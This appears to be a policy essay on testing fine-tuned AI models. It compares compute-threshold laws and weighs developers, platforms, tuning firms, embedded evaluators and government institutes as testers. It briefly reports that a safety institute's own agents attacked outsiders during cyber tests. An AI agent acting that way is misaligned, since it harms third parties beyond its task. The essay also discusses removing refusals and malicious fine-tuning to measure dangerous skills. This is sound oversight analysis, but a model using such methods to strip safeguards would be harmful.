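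The American definitions close a loophole by counting all of a model's training together. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer with a model just below a regulatory threshold. Instead of training a larger model from scratch, the developer fine-tunes the old one on a large amount of general data and argues that neither stage crossed the threshold by itself.

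The rule covers little specialist training. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the example took about one sixteenth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold, and fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens adds too little to matter. Fine-tuning of that size would push a model over the threshold only if the original was already almost exactly at it.

It is less clear whether a small company counts as a frontier developer when it fine-tunes someone else's model that is already above the threshold. The RAISE Act's definition counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Treating a company that spent $50 on fine-tuning as the developer of a frontier model would be strange, and a small company would not face the heavier duties anyway. California limits those duties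 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's amendment also bases them on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The laws matter more for large developers' own specialist models. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which include cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human intervention and expert-level help with biological weapons, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. GPT-Rosalind and GPT-6 Cyber raise these concerns. The final law does not require independent checks of such models, although earlier proposals included third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety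 act*.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models. It would have covered a model made from a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 1047*. That was 30% of the bill's threshold for original models, close to the fraction the EU later chose. Like the EU's threshold, it would have missed specialist training that uses little compute.

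### Five candidates for the job

Since the law leaves most fine-tuned models unchecked, it is worth asking who could check them well.

| Who checks | Access | Expertise | Independence | Cost | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Complete for the base model; may never see versions tuned elsewhere | High at large developers | Low for its own products | Moderate, since it can reuse existing tests | Strong for models it hosts; none over copies already published |
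| Hosting platform | Training data and both models | Good at automation; varies by field | Limited, because it wants to keep customers | Low per job if automated | Strong on its own service |
| Company that tunes | Its data and the tuned model; full access to the base only if open-weight | Knows its field but may not know how to test for danger | Very low | Heavy for a small company | Can withhold its own product |
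| External evaluator | Whatever the company grants | High, but scarce | Better, depending on payment and future access | High | Usually none |
| Government institute | Legal powers in some places, cooperation in others | High at a few institutes | Strong from companies, less so from politics | High, paid by the public | Depends on the law; the European Commission has it |

No candidate tester does well on every criterion. The companies that can test most easily have a commercial interest in the result, and the more independent testers can examine only a small share of tuned models.

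### The developer and the platform

The case for having the original developer test a modified model is strongest for closed models. The developer can build a helpful-only version, knows how the model performed before fine-tuning and has already paid for many of the tests. Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss also supports having developers do some of the testing for open-weight models, because only the developer can test what malicious fine-tuning could make a model do before anyone outside the company has a copy.

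But a developer cannot try every kind of data that customers may later use, and it also decides what its results mean. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that a model's safety profile depends partly on judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. The law doesn't compel developers to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help in cases like GPT-5.6-Cyber, where OpenAI announced its verdict without the results behind it.

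Egler and colleagues' cheap automated auditor is the best evidence for making platforms test modified models, since they already have the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data. A platform can also act on a bad result immediately by refusing to deploy the model. The Commission's suggestion that control over the parameters may determine who modified a model also supports giving platforms this responsibility.

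A platform could fairly reply that customers pay it to make models more capable. But if a model's capabilities increased greatly, the platform could restrict who may use it instead of blocking it. A stricter platform might still lose customers to a more permissive one, and anyone with an open-weight model can avoid platforms altogether by training it on rented or private computers.

### The company that tunes, and the burden on small firms

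A company that fine-tunes a model knows what it trained the model to do and who will use it. It also chose to add the new ability, so there is a good argument that it should measure that ability.

The main objection is cost. If a capability evaluation took one specialist a week at $100 an hour (invented figures), it would cost $4,000, more than 80 times as much as the computing for the 100-million-token job. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might give up on its product or do a superficial test to satisfy the regulator. The Commission gives a similar reason for exempting most modifiers.

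The number of models makes the problem worse. With 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, testing each for a week would take about 2,000 full-time specialists, most of whom would be testing customer-service chatbots and document classifiers. If automatic checks could pick out the 1% of jobs with the largest gains in hazardous skills, about 20 specialists could test those.

These numbers are a reason not to require a full evaluation of every model, but they don't justify skipping checks altogether. Short tests before and after fine-tuning would be enough for most small companies working in security, biology or chemistry. The original developer could help by publishing scores for a helpful-only version of its model, so that each company would not have to remove the refusals itself. A rule requiring these tests would also need to cover companies that give their models away, since a free model can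 spread further than a paid one.

### External evaluators

Support for outside testing grew in September 2026, when leaders of several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators, independent testers who get long-term, employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is developing it or using it internally. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

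Embedded evaluators would be well placed to measure what specialist training adds. They could use the same tools to test the base model, its helpful-only version and the specialist model at several stages of training, and then see when a dangerous skill appeared. A tester who receives only the finished model a week before release can do little of this.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies start these assessments now and that evaluators report in detail at least every quarter. Its three priority areas are monitoring AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and whether models' goals match their developers' intentions. Companies and evaluators would have to add specialist products to that list.

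Outside testing also has to be independent and public to carry much weight. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories say that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. They also say the evaluator should keep full editorial control. METR's review of gpt-oss fell short of at least this last condition, because OpenAI had the right to approve it before publication. Microsoft's third party can't be judged by these standards because it is unnamed.

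Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's separate independence standard has serious loopholes. The standard does not cover recent employment at the company under evaluation, past consulting or pending job offers, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that a company can influence an evaluator's current findings by controlling its access to future models. Refusing all payment would not solve this problem, because the evaluator would still need access to models to do its work.

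Companies still control a great deal under the first agreements. On November 16, OpenAI signed up four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement doesn't give them the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

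The EU's AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from a provider's managerial, financial and operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, lists open questions, including who should grade embedded evaluators, when a company may delay or censor their reports, and whether individual evaluators should face cooling-off periods.

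### Government institutes

Supporters of government testing can point out that the other possible testers lack independence or power. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

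The European Commission can evaluate AI models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Those powers are the strongest argument for involving the state. Government institutes may also have classified knowledge about attackers that private testers lack. But expertise has limits without powers like the Commission's. In the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the British and American institutes could measure what the Chinese models did but could not stop their developers from publishing them.

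The main objection is limited capacity. A few institutes struggle to keep up with major base models and could not examine tens of thousands of fine-tuned ones. AISI also had to suspend its riskiest cyber tests after its own agents attacked outsiders. Martino Lena adds that a regulator with full access may still have to rely on companies' own definitions of safety.

Government institutes would do more good by designing standard tests, checking samples of other testers' work and examining the few specialised models with unusually large gains. Platforms could run the standard tests on the models they host, and companies could run them on open-weight models they tune themselves. If scores rose sharply, an external evaluator would examine the model, and a regulator could block its release if the results were bad enough. The computing threshold could remain as a backstop for very large modifications,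 but would no longer determine whether anyone looked for dangerous capabilities.

This arrangement would work for companies that intend to follow the law. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it in private will not run the tests or report the results. The only useful check in that case is to test the original model before its developer publishes it, and that test has to include an attempt to train the model for harm.
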